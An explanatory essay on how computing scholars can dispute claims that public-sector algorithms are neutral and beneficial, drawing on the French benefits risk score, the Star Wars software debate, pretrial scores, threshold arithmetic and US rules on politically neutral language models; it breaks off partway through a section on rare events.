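# How computing scholars can contest claims that algorithms are neutral and beneficial in policy debates

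## What computing scholars are asked to contest, and why them

Public bodies use algorithms to choose whom to inspect, whom to hold before trial and whom to house first. Officials often present these tools as neutral and say they can only help. Computing scholars are researchers in computer science, machine learning, statistics or security who draw on that expertise when they speak in public. They have disputed claims of this kind since the Cold War, when the tool was a missile defense system. In 2020, six academics argued that people with this training are unusually well placed to dispute such claims.

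The French family benefits system provides a clear example of what computing scholars can contest. Its 101 local funds pay 13.8 million households. Its national office, Cnaf, gives inspectors a risk score, which they consider alongside other information when deciding whose file to check. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (Cnaf, 2026) describes the version in use since January 2026, which identifies the files most likely to contain an overpayment of more than €600 over six months. A check may lead to a demand for repayment or, sometimes, a back payment to the household.

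An algorithm is any explicit series of steps that turns inputs into an output. A model is a formula that statisticians fit to past cases so that it estimates something nobody yet knows about a new one. Cnaf's model is a logistic regression, which the agency says it chose because people can read it. The formula multiplies each fact in the file by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

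p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The x's are facts such as the household's income relative to the minimum wage, whether the claimant and partner work, and how often the household has moved on or off minimum income support in two years. The b's are the weights, which Cnaf has published. The target variable is the recorded outcome that the builders set the model to predict, here the overpayment above €600.

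A neutrality claim is a claim that a tool favours no values, groups or policies over others. Cnaf makes this claim about its score without using the word "neutral", mostly by listing the data it left out: nationality, gender, address, records of how people use their online accounts, and the history of earlier checks and disputes. The agency acknowledges that it included the claimant's economic situation, which it says was unavoidable.

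A benefit claim is a claim that using a tool makes things better than they would be without it. Cnaf claims that the score helps it pay people exactly what the law entitles them to. It also says the score selects fewer than 1% of the 31.5 million checks it makes each year, but most of those checks are automatic. The score selects 6.5%, or roughly 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carry out on documents or in person.

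Opponents reject both claims. La Quadrature du Net, in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), reported that 25 organisations were asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the scoring. The group says that low income, unemployment and disability benefits raise a person's score, and that Cnaf acknowledged discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study. The assurance that a human decides is also open to doubt. Minutes of the agency's ethics committee, which Cnaf (2025) published, record a warning that the process could legally count as an automated decision if the score effectively determines the outcome.

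Lawyers, unions, claimants' groups and digital rights activists already contest claims that algorithms are neutral and beneficial, so it is fair to ask what computing scholars would add.

### The argument of 2020

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe et al., 2020) responded to criticism of the growing body of computer science research on fairness. Critics objected that much of this work took an unjust world as given and adjusted decisions only at the margin. For instance, a method that equalises college offers between groups can become a cheap substitute for better teaching in poor neighbourhoods. Abebe and colleagues accepted much of this criticism, but they still thought computing could serve people who want larger changes, and they described four roles in which it might.

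Computing serves as a diagnostic when it measures a social problem and shows how it appears in a technical system, as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did when they found that commercial facial analysis performed worse on women and on people with darker skin. It serves as a formalizer when it makes people define what they want precisely, because no program can run on a phrase like "the best interests of the child". It serves as a rebuttal when it shows the limits of a technical measure and of the policies that rest on it. It serves as a synecdoche, a part that stands for a whole, when it draws fresh attention to an old problem, as Virginia Eubanks did when she got people to read about poverty by writing about welfare algorithms.

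The relevant role here is rebuttal, a word Abebe and colleagues use broadly. It can mean testimony, as when computing scholars told US immigration authorities that no method could reliably score visa applicants for their future contribution to society. It can also mean proof. Two of those colleagues, Kleinberg and Raghavan, had helped prove that no risk score can achieve certain kinds of equal treatment when the groups differ in how often the predicted behaviour occurs. Rebuttal can also come through the gradual influence of a research consensus, which Abebe and colleagues credit with reducing lawmakers' enthusiasm for paperless voting machines and for government "backdoors" into encrypted messages.

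A rebuttal can also expand what policymakers think is possible. Researchers on refugee resettlement have argued that matching families to towns better would improve how the families fare, and that towns would therefore accept more refugees. This contradicts the assumption that the number of places is fixed. By contrast, a system that allocates scarce housing beds as well as possible may make it clear that the city needs more beds.

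The authors warned that an official who hears that a tool is inaccurate may order a more accurate one, even if the objector wanted no tool at all. Officials may also conclude too much from a rebuttal. For example, they may take the fact that no software can identify hate speech perfectly as a reason for platforms not to try filtering any of it.

The case for rebuttal contains three claims, and each would need its own kind of evidence.

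One claim is that technical experts are especially effective at disputing others' claims about a tool's neutrality and capability. To test that comparison, a researcher would need to have a computer scientist and, say, a welfare lawyer raise the same objection, then see which of them persuaded an official.

Another claim is that technical work can distract from nontechnical remedies. Evidence for it would have to come from budgets and agendas that show what a city stopped considering once it had a model to improve.

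The authors' boldest claim is that scholars who acknowledge the political valence of their own work make it harder for others to exploit that work, both in practice and in rhetoric. A tool's political valence is the way it favours some interests, values or policies over others, whatever its makers intended.

Abebe and colleagues support the three claims with examples but don't measure any of them. That is reasonable for a nine-page paper that calls its own proposals modest, but the examples are spread unevenly across the claims. Several show experts denying that a tool can do something. In a few of those cases the government later gave up the plan, which suggests that the experts had an effect but doesn't prove it. None of the examples shows a scholar preventing a misuse by openly stating their values. The first example the paper gives after that claim is the visa letter, whose signatories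 were criticising somebody else's project.

### Where the ideas came from

The idea that technologies have a political valence is much older than machine learning. Its best-known source is political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Connolly (2024), in *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*, retells Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which encouraged a shift from small family farms to large agribusiness, though an engineer could have designed it solely to pick tomatoes. Winner also held that some technologies suit some political orders better than others. Nuclear power, for example, fits centralised, hierarchical control, while solar power may better suit dispersed, egalitarian arrangements.

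In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They classified bias by its source. It may come from existing prejudices in society, from technical constraints and shortcuts, or it may emerge only in use, when the people or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. This classification can help anyone contest a claim of neutrality, because an agency that has addressed one source, for example by deleting nationality from the data, may not have addressed the others.

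Philip Agre, who trained as an artificial intelligence researcher, wrote a 1997 essay on the lessons of trying to reform the field. He described how poorly its members understood criticism unless it came as a working system. Agre wanted practitioners to keep building while questioning the assumptions behind their work. Ben Green has since gone further and asked data scientists to see themselves as political actors.

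The usual name for the worry about distraction, solutionism, comes from Evgeny Morozov's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), which attacked the habit of treating social problems as ones that technology can solve. "Roles for Computing in Social Change" (2020) also rejected solutionism emphatically, but unlike harsher critics of solutionism, it argued that technical people could help to resist it.

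### Why an expert's word might count for more

The obvious reason to ask computing scholars is their knowledge. An official who hears from a vendor that a system can predict fraud has little means of checking the claim, and someone who builds such systems has more. But a good part of these scholars' authority probably comes from the fact that they speak against the interest of their own field when they say a computer cannot do a job. An official learns very little from the same objection when it comes from a critic who has always disliked computers.

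Connolly observes that academic computing stands to gain prestige and grants as AI advances, and cites a finding that only 1% of the most highly cited machine learning papers mentioned possible social or ethical concerns. Abebe and colleagues want computing scholars to contest claims that algorithms are neutral and beneficial, but most have not done so. Objections from those who do may carry weight partly because they are rare.

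Relying on such authority has costs, and they were all on view in 1985.

### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", was to detect a Soviet attack and shoot down the missiles in flight, which would require computers to control the battle. The programme's office set up a panel to identify the computing problems that had to be solved. David Parnas, a panel member and software engineer at the University of Victoria, had worked on navy aircraft software and did not object to defence research. On 28 June 1985 he resigned from the panel and submitted eight short essays explaining why.

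In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas first explained why software fails. Traditional engineering relies on continuous mathematics, in which a small change in input produces a small change in output, so careful engineers can rule out surprises. Software jumps between separate states, which are far too many to test and lack the repetitive structure that lets a hardware designer test one small part and then copy it. Even the best programmers therefore release programs with errors, and the programs become reliable only through use and repair.

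Parnas argued that nobody could ever have grounds to trust missile defence software, even if programmers could write it. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys when nobody could know the characteristics of either before the battle. It would run on a network that the enemy might already have partly destroyed, in ways nobody could predict. Nobody could test it realistically, and the fighting would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

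Other computing experts with equally good credentials publicly disagreed. Charles Seitz of Caltech, who stayed on the panel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, "I'm not convinced that it's either feasible or infeasible." John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote that the critics were speaking "beyond their competence" to help a political cause. He pointed to AT&T's telephone switching software, which had worked from the moment the company turned it on. It had 50 million lines of code, compared with an estimated 6 to 10 million instructions for missile defence. He added that engineers could simulate conditions worse than a real attack and prove parts of a program correct.

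The telephone comparison answers an objection about size, but Parnas's central objection was that programmers cannot know an enemy's plans. Telephone callers do not try to defeat the exchange. Simulations have the same gap because they include only the attacks their designers thought of. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) returned to a debate at MIT, later used for teaching, in which Seitz argued that a hierarchical design would make the software manageable. Bowyer's rough summary is that Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it", and he judged that Parnas's argument survived. An official in 1985 would have had trouble reaching that verdict because both sides cited long experience, with Parnas citing more than 20 years of research and McCarthy citing 30.

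In *Speaking as scientists*, Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology policy, found that physicists reached some consensus by appealing to laws of nature, while computing professionals stayed divided between theory and practice. Computing has no agreed body of laws to cite, and anyone who relies on expertise in it should expect an equally distinguished expert to disagree.

According to a Physics World review of Slayton's book on the subject, software objections of this kind began to register with the Reagan administration only when Parnas, a senior software engineer, resigned. Others had already raised them. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, recalls setting out the same objection in *The Atlantic* that June. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had been raising it for longer.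 Its members studied military planning documents and told the public what computers in weapons systems could not be trusted to do.

This is about as close as the episode comes to the comparison that the 2020 claim about effectiveness requires, and it supports a narrower claim. The members of the Palo Alto group were computing experts too, but Parnas also had a seat on the government's own panel, $1,000 a day to give up, and a record of military work that made him hard to dismiss as a pacifist. A resignation is also more newsworthy than a newsletter.

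He wrote in 1985 that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments". The Palo Alto group had also debated what grounds to argue on. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes internal discussions, often led by the researcher Lucy Suchman, about whether to object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favoured the technical case, which dominated the group's early public work, although its members had come together out of alarm at nuclear war. Some computer scientists at Berkeley combined technical and political objections. Their petition, the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise".

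In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas said that developing the technology was dangerous because it would provoke more nuclear weapons, that the US military was not a force for security, and that the peace movement should concentrate on winning votes. He may have come to these views late, since he said the programme had opened his eyes. Either way, he disclaimed any political motive when he wrote the most influential rebuttal of the period. This is in tension with the 2020 advice to acknowledge the politics of one's work. Experts who follow that advice may gain protection against misuse but lose some of the standing that made officials listen, and the Parnas case does not show how large either effect is.

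A purely technical case also weakens as circumstances change. Finn and DuPont write that when the Cold War ended, arguments about unreliable software lost much of their force and the Palo Alto group lost direction. In 1990 the newly founded Electronic Frontier Foundation gave the group $275,000 earmarked for online civil liberties, which probably saved it from collapse. The group had begun by urging limits on computing, but it increasingly argued for computing's spread. Finn and DuPont attribute part of the change to its members' early stance as professionals who know best, which they think prepared the way for technocracy.

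Nor did winning the technical argument decide the policy. The United States never built the system Reagan described, but it spent $22 billion over eight years on the attempt. Supporters later said that the effort had helped to break the Soviet Union whether or not the shield could work. In 2001, as Bowyer recounts, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that even a missile defence that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate. A president revived the larger ambition in January 2025 with an executive order for what is now called Golden Dome, and Moric (2025), in *Dome of Delusion*, puts the first allocation at $25 billion. The programme is exempt from the Pentagon's usual "fly before you buy" rules, according to Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*

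## Finding the value choices in a tool that is called neutral

Parnas disputed what software could do. Disputing whether a tool is neutral is a different task, because "neutral" has several meanings and an agency can defend one while its critics attack another. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect it. Some respondents who gave opposite answers may have agreed without knowing it, because they may have meant different things by bias.

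### What "neutral" can mean

Officials who call a tool neutral may mean that it applies the same rule to everyone, that nobody intended it to favour anyone, or that it ignores protected traits such as race and sex. They may also mean that it produces equal results for different groups, or that its design involves no value judgements. A tool can be neutral in several of these senses but not in another.

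A medical example from Johnson shows how much the meanings of "neutral" can differ. In 1992 US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with one recommended dose for men and women, because the clinical trials had not allowed for average sex differences in metabolism. The recommendation applied the same rule to everyone, ignored sex, and presumably wasn't meant to harm women. Two decades later researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving.

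The French benefits score divides in a similar way. Cnaf applies the same weights to every household, and its critics do not need to show that anyone there wanted to harm the poor. Its list of omitted data covers some protected traits, as well as address, which could serve as a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for race. But the list does not answer every charge of discrimination, because the law also protects disability and, according to La Quadrature du Net, the score still takes disability benefits into account.

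"Equal results" can mean several things. COMPAS is a commercial program that gives US judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of it and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A score can be equally accurate for two groups and still make that error more often in one of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan helped prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable for any imperfect score when the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of people in each who reoffend.

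Choosing at random still requires a value choice. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and decides to pick at random. If it draws from all six, each candidate has an equal chance, but a Republican is picked two times in three. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The editor has to decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties.

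### Whether a design can be free of values

Philosophers argue mostly about whether a design can be free of value judgements. On a popular view, tools are neutral and only how people use them is good or bad. A risk score is then like a temperature reading, and the person who reads it decides whether to wear a coat. Johnson describes how a defender might apply this view to COMPAS. The maker's 2015 guide lists five steps in managing a case, from assessment to evaluating the results, and the program supplies only the assessment. A judge can use the same score to refuse bail or to decide who should get help to avoid reoffending, so any harm seems to come from the judge's decision.

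The argument from inductive risk, an older argument about science, supports the opposite view. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be", which is an ethical question. A factory should demand more evidence that its buckles work if they are for car seat belts than if they are for trousers. Heather Douglas later added that scientists speak with authority in public decisions, so they have a duty to consider what happens if they are wrong.

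Johnson extends the argument to machine learning, in which programs find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases. Deciding how accurate a program needs to be requires considering who gets hurt by its errors. A program that recognises human shapes might be good enough at 75% accuracy if it only switches on office lights, but in a self-driving car it should be close to perfect.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a good defense of value-free science in 1956, arguing that scientists can state a probability and let others decide, without accepting or rejecting a hypothesis themselves. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that stating a probability of 0.7 means accepting the hypothesis that 0.7 is the right figure, which might also be a harmful mistake. Defenders respond that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis is not the same as accepting it. Their opponents say no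 actual scientist reasons in this ideal way, but Johnson grants that a computer might come closer to it than a person does. Even then, Jeffrey's defense might cover only programs that stop at stating a probability, and most go on to classify people or trigger decisions, for example by listing households for inspectors to visit.

Johnson also makes a broader argument, adapted from the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can cleanly separate scientific virtues such as simplicity from social values. For example, treating men's and women's bodies as the same made for a simpler drug trial, but it also suited men. In *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025, Sterkenburg finds this argument too hasty. The main example is a 1989 program for reading handwritten digits. Its designers kept the number of adjustable parameters low because theory suggested that a more constrained network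 would do better on digits it had not seen, and they built in knowledge about how shapes work. Both choices gave reason to expect correct answers, and neither has an obvious connection to politics.

Sterkenburg still agrees that purely truth-seeking reasons don't settle every design choice. The designers could not train the network on a simple count of its mistakes, because the training method needs an error measure that changes smoothly. They used the average squared error instead, which was convenient but not the only defensible choice. Sterkenburg mostly leaves inductive risk aside, but notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument for values in machine learning. If a computing scholar says that everything in a model is political, an agency's statistician could rebut the claim by giving a sound technical reason for some part of it. Arguing from inductive risk is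 safer because the scholar can identify a particular number in the tool that somebody had to choose.

For Phillips-Brown, a system is neutral only if values external to its aim play no part in how it produces results. A search engine aims at relevance, but relevance has several dimensions. Someone who types "hurricane" might get a detailed page about how hurricanes form or a short one about Hurricane Katrina, which is better known. Relevance alone does not determine which should come first, so the designers have to bring in something else. The searcher's purpose sometimes settles the order, but a child who is merely curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to settle it.

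Designers therefore cannot avoid using external values to supplement the aim where it leaves a gap, but they can avoid letting those values override it where it gives a clear answer. As an example of overriding, Phillips-Brown cites Google, which the European Union fined €2.42 billion after finding that it favoured its own shopping service over competitors. But overriding can also be right, as when a search engine refuses to return child abuse images to people who want them.

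Phillips-Brown calls neutrality a red herring, so critics who show that an algorithm is not neutral have not yet made an objection to it. They also have to name the value that shaped the results and explain why that value should not have shaped them.

An agency can retreat to the more modest claim that one kind of value, such as party politics, played no part. Phillips-Brown accepts that this can be true but points out that it may not satisfy the people who lose out. If a search engine gives heavy weight to how well known a topic is, small parties will rank lower even though nobody considered politics when setting the weight. A small party can reasonably complain, because a different weighting would have produced equally relevant results.

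### Five places to look

To name a value in a tool, a computing scholar has to find the decision that introduced it. The builders of a tool that scores people choose, roughly in this order, the target variable, the data, the objective, the threshold, and what happens to the person flagged. For each decision, the scholar can ask what else the builders could have chosen and whom that would have helped.

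The target variable deserves attention first because every later step depends on it. At a US bail hearing, the legal risk is that the accused will flee the jurisdiction or violently harm someone before trial. Abebe and colleagues, drawing on work by Koepke and Robinson, point out that some pretrial tools predict something much broader, such as whether the person will miss any court appearance. Many people miss court because they have no transport or are confused about the time and place. The judge then can't distinguish a high score for someone without a car from a high score for someone likely to flee, and the tool exaggerates the danger posed by the person without a car. A scholar can expose such a mismatch by writing the legal question next to the recorded outcome and describing the people who fit one but not the other.

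Agencies may answer that their records show missed court dates but not the reasons for them. That may be true, but it doesn't justify treating a missed date as flight, since the person may have missed a bus. It is a reason to collect better records or to tell judges what the score measures.

Some tools combine several targets in one score. Phillips-Brown imagines a pretrial score that covers both reoffending and flight. If one defendant is slightly more likely to reoffend and another slightly more likely to flee, the two aims alone do not determine who should score higher, so the builders must decide how much weight to give each risk.

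Cnaf's target includes overpayments but not underpayments of the same size. Including both would have better fitted the agency's stated aim of paying people exactly what they are owed. The agency may have good reasons for its choice, such as protecting public money, but those reasons are value judgments that a legislator could weigh.

Scholars can find value choices in the data by asking what the records measure. Arrest records show what the police did, which is related to how much crime people committed but differs from it. Official findings of child neglect or disability likewise depend on whom officials investigated and what standard they applied. If a benefits agency trains a model on past inspections, the scholar should ask whether the agency chose those cases at random. If inspectors chose them, the model may learn whom they tended to suspect. Abebe and colleagues add that builders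 often use whatever data they already have because gathering more costs money. Some activists who oppose pretrial scores are trying to change what the courts can count, for instance by producing measurable evidence of an accused person's community support.

Builders can also be open about their value choices. Johnson discusses a method by Johndrow and Lum, who used rearrest data because they had none on actual crime, and who knew that rearrests reflected bias against black people. They adjusted their model so that its predictions had the same distribution for black and white defendants, and said that policymakers and ethicists should judge whether this was right. Johnson doubts that the same adjustment would suit every group. Women commit fewer crimes than men overall, for example, so equalising scores between the sexes might be a mistake.

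A tool's objective is the quantity its builders tell the computer to maximise or minimise. Two reasonable people can share a goal and write different objectives for it. Abebe and colleagues describe earlier research on giving subsidies to households that a sudden loss of income could ruin. One possible objective is to minimise the expected number of households that end up in trouble, and another is to minimise the highest risk that any household faces. In some cases the two objectives prioritise households in exactly opposite orders.

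Suppose, for example, that there is one subsidy to give and two households that could receive it. Household A has a 90% chance of ruin, which the subsidy would cut to 85%. Household B has a 40% chance, which it would cut to 10%. The first objective favours B, because giving B the subsidy reduces the expected number of ruined households from 1.3 to 1.0, while giving it to A reduces that number only to 1.25. The second objective favours A, because giving A the subsidy lowers the highest risk from 90% to 85%, while giving it to B leaves the highest risk at 90%. Both objectives use the same probabilities, so more accurate predictions would not settle which household to help.

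The threshold is the score above which a tool triggers action for or against a person. Here inductive risk becomes arithmetic. Let p be the probability that someone has the trait the agency is looking for, such as a large overpayment. Call the harm of wrongly flagging a person C_FP, for false positive, and the harm of missing someone who has the trait C_FN, for false negative. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because 1 − p is the chance that the flag is wrong. Leaving the person alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

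(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and rearranging gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

For example, a model correctly sorts 1,000 people by their probability of having the trait: 400 at 0.1, 300 at 0.3, 200 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.9. On average, 320 have the trait. A threshold of 0.2 flags everyone except the first 400. About 210 + 100 + 10 = 320 of the 600 people flagged are false alarms, and the tool misses about 40 people with the trait. A threshold of 0.8 flags only the last 100. About 10 of those are false alarms, and the misses rise to 40 + 90 + 100 = 230. The last two columns give the total harm when the less serious error counts as 1 and the more serious one as 4.

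| Threshold | People flagged | Expected false alarms | Expected misses | Total harm if a miss is four times as bad | Total harm if a false alarm is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 | 320 | 40 | 480 | 1,320 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 230 | 930 | 270 |

The model is the same in both rows, and each row is the better policy for someone. A vendor could also describe the tool in two flattering ways. At the high threshold, its precision, the share of flagged people who have the trait, is 90%. At the low threshold, precision is only 47%, but the tool finds 280 of the 320 people it is looking for, compared with 90 at the high threshold. The false positive rate, the share of people without the trait whom the tool flags, is about 1.5% at the high threshold and 47% at the low one. An official who hears only one of these numbers learns very little about the tool.

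Setting the threshold at 0.5 is also a value choice, since it is right only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. If an agency says it never chose a threshold because it had a fixed number of inspectors, the value choice is in the budget, since somebody decided how many inspectors to hire. In the example, an office with enough staff for 100 checks behaves as if a false alarm were between one and nine times as bad as a miss.

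The formula omits the staff time that even justified inspections take, and the model's probabilities may be wrong. A single figure for C_FP also hides the fact that errors harm some people more than others. Johnson cites the argument that black people already suffer disproportionately in the US criminal justice system, so a wrong label may do more damage to a black defendant than to a white one. Scholars should present the calculation as a way to make an agency state its priorities, not as a way to determine what those priorities ought to be.

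The threshold should also depend on what happens to the person flagged. If people at high risk of missing court get a text message with the date and address, a false alarm might be a hundredth as bad as a miss. The threshold then falls to about 0.01, and everybody in the example gets a message. If they are jailed instead, a false alarm means locking up someone who would have turned up, so the threshold should be far higher. The scholar therefore needs to find out what staff do with the score, whether they can ignore it, and how a person can challenge the result.

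The view that only a tool's uses can be good or bad is partly right. If a company sells only probabilities, the agency that buys them chooses the threshold and the response, and critics should raise those choices with the agency. But the builders chose the target, the data and the objective before any judge or inspector saw a score, so those choices are part of the tool itself.

### How much governments disclose

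Outsiders can follow this procedure only if someone publishes the choices. Canada released its first government-wide register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. It found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, mainly to make work more efficient. It also found that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and seldom as decision-making that a person might contest. Entries have fields for details such as users, capabilities, data sources, results and vendors, but the paper found much less about staff discretion, training or how people handle uncertainty.

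That covers perhaps one of the five places to look. The fields the paper lists don't include thresholds or the consequences of errors. An "internal" tool can also affect people outside the agency. Cnaf's score would count as internal because inspectors are the ones who use it, but it still affects whom they investigate.

Das and colleagues examined the register but did not audit the systems, and their view that omissions are meaningful is an interpretation. A short entry does not prove that a department has no policy on discretion. Since 2019, Canada has required federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for automated decision systems, and those assessments may contain some of the missing detail. A scholar preparing an objection should ask for the assessment before claiming that nobody considered the question.

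### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States has gone further and made neutrality a requirement. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, only if its developer followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means that the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that it does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

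The order's complaint is coherent. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. In Phillips-Brown's terms, the makers' social aims overrode accuracy, and the makers could have avoided this. But the order also makes its own value judgement by naming one ideology as the problem and counting the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

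The order prohibits intentional favouritism, but it does not require a design without values. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgements, for instance by publishing the standing instructions they give the model. A developer whose model leans one way may therefore not have broken the rule if the lean is accidental, or if it is deliberate and disclosed.

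The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They must put the principles into new contracts for language models and give staff a way to report answers that violate them. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. An agency can ask for more, such as results from paired prompts on political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model.

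The memo sets no test that a model must pass, so each agency has to judge compliance from the vendor's documents. It also applies mainly to language models, and agencies decide whether to extend it to other kinds of AI. A tool that scores benefit claimants or defendants could therefore remain outside a policy whose stated purpose is unbiased AI. National security systems are exempt too, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable.

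Agencies have been putting the rules into practice during 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff instructions in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, worked on a standard AI clause over the summer. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of its revised draft, including the "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The GSA issued the clause around 1 October, before formal rulemaking. According to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, the clause would take effect on 19 October and included some of the changes that industry groups had requested. The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on both principles, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*,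 on 23 October. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Fisher and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a measurable definition. On a question where people hold opposing values, such as whether abortion should be legal, each side's approval of an answer is scored from 0 to 1. The definition first excludes any answer that could gain approval from one side without losing any from the other. This rules out a bland refusal to answer, which may favour nobody but leaves both sides dissatisfied. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

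Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 contested US issues. They collected 200 questions from Reddit, some neutrally worded and others angry, and generated eight answers to each. Five were ordinary responses from different companies' models. For the other three, they told GPT 5.4 to argue for one side, to argue for the other, and to give each side a short paragraph. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

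On every issue, both sides highly approved of at least one answer, and the balanced format ranked as the most neutral more often than any other format. Its approval differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, and people rated it less than 10% below an answer that favored their own side. On average, liberals approved of the ordinary answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, but this was not true of Grok's answers. The pattern varied by issue.

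These results suggest that an approximation is possible, at least for American survey participants reading single answers. But the method still involves the kinds of value choices that the procedure is meant to find. Stray and colleagues chose the issues, picked one survey question to define the two sides of each, and gave both sides equal weight regardless of size. They acknowledge that someone might prefer approval in proportion to each side's size. They also limited the study to disputes about values, which makes sense because an answer to a factual question could please both sides and be false.

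Their definition also differs from the government's. Compliance with the order depends on what developers intended and disclosed, while balanced approval depends on how readers on each side react. A model whose ordinary answers please liberals more than conservatives would fall short of Stray and colleagues' standard, but it might still comply with the order if nobody had built in the lean on purpose. When a vendor calls its model neutral in a federal contract, the claim may be true of the vendor's intentions, but an official could easily take it as a claim about the model's answers.

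## Showing what no version of the tool can do

A company can usually fix a fault in its own product. Abebe and colleagues recount that Microsoft and IBM reported improving their systems after Buolamwini and Gebru published their findings on unequal accuracy in facial analysis. This helped people who wanted equal accuracy, but it did not help those who wanted the police to stop using facial recognition, and it may have weakened their case.

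Sometimes a critic should ask only for a repair. Ballot scanners in Georgia and several other states shuffle their electronic records so that nobody can match a ballot to a voter. In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (CITP Blog, 2026), Max Springer describes using AI tools and public records to undo the shuffle and recover the order of 1.5 million ballots from Georgia's May 2026 primary. The flaw has been public since 2022 and a software update removes it, but some states have not installed the update. This is a scandal, but it isn't a reason to think that scanners can never protect a secret ballot.

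An objection to a whole class of tools is stronger than an objection to one tool because an official can't answer it by ordering a better version. But every such objection rests on assumptions, and a defender can rebut it by showing that one of them is false. The assumptions differ a lot between the four kinds of limit below.

### Rare events

Suppose 10 million people apply for visas and 100 of them are threats. A screening tool correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 threats, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 applicants, which is about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in 1,000 is correct.

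The vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as 99% accurate. A program that flagged nobody would be 99.999% accurate on the same applicants, so overall accuracy tells an official almost nothing when the trait is rare. Precision is more useful. If p is the base rate, d is the share of real threats the tool detects and f is its false positive rate, then

precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

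When p is very small, most flags are wrong unless f is about as small. For half the flags in the example to be correct, the tool could flag only about one innocent applicant in 100,000, a thousand times fewer than it does now.

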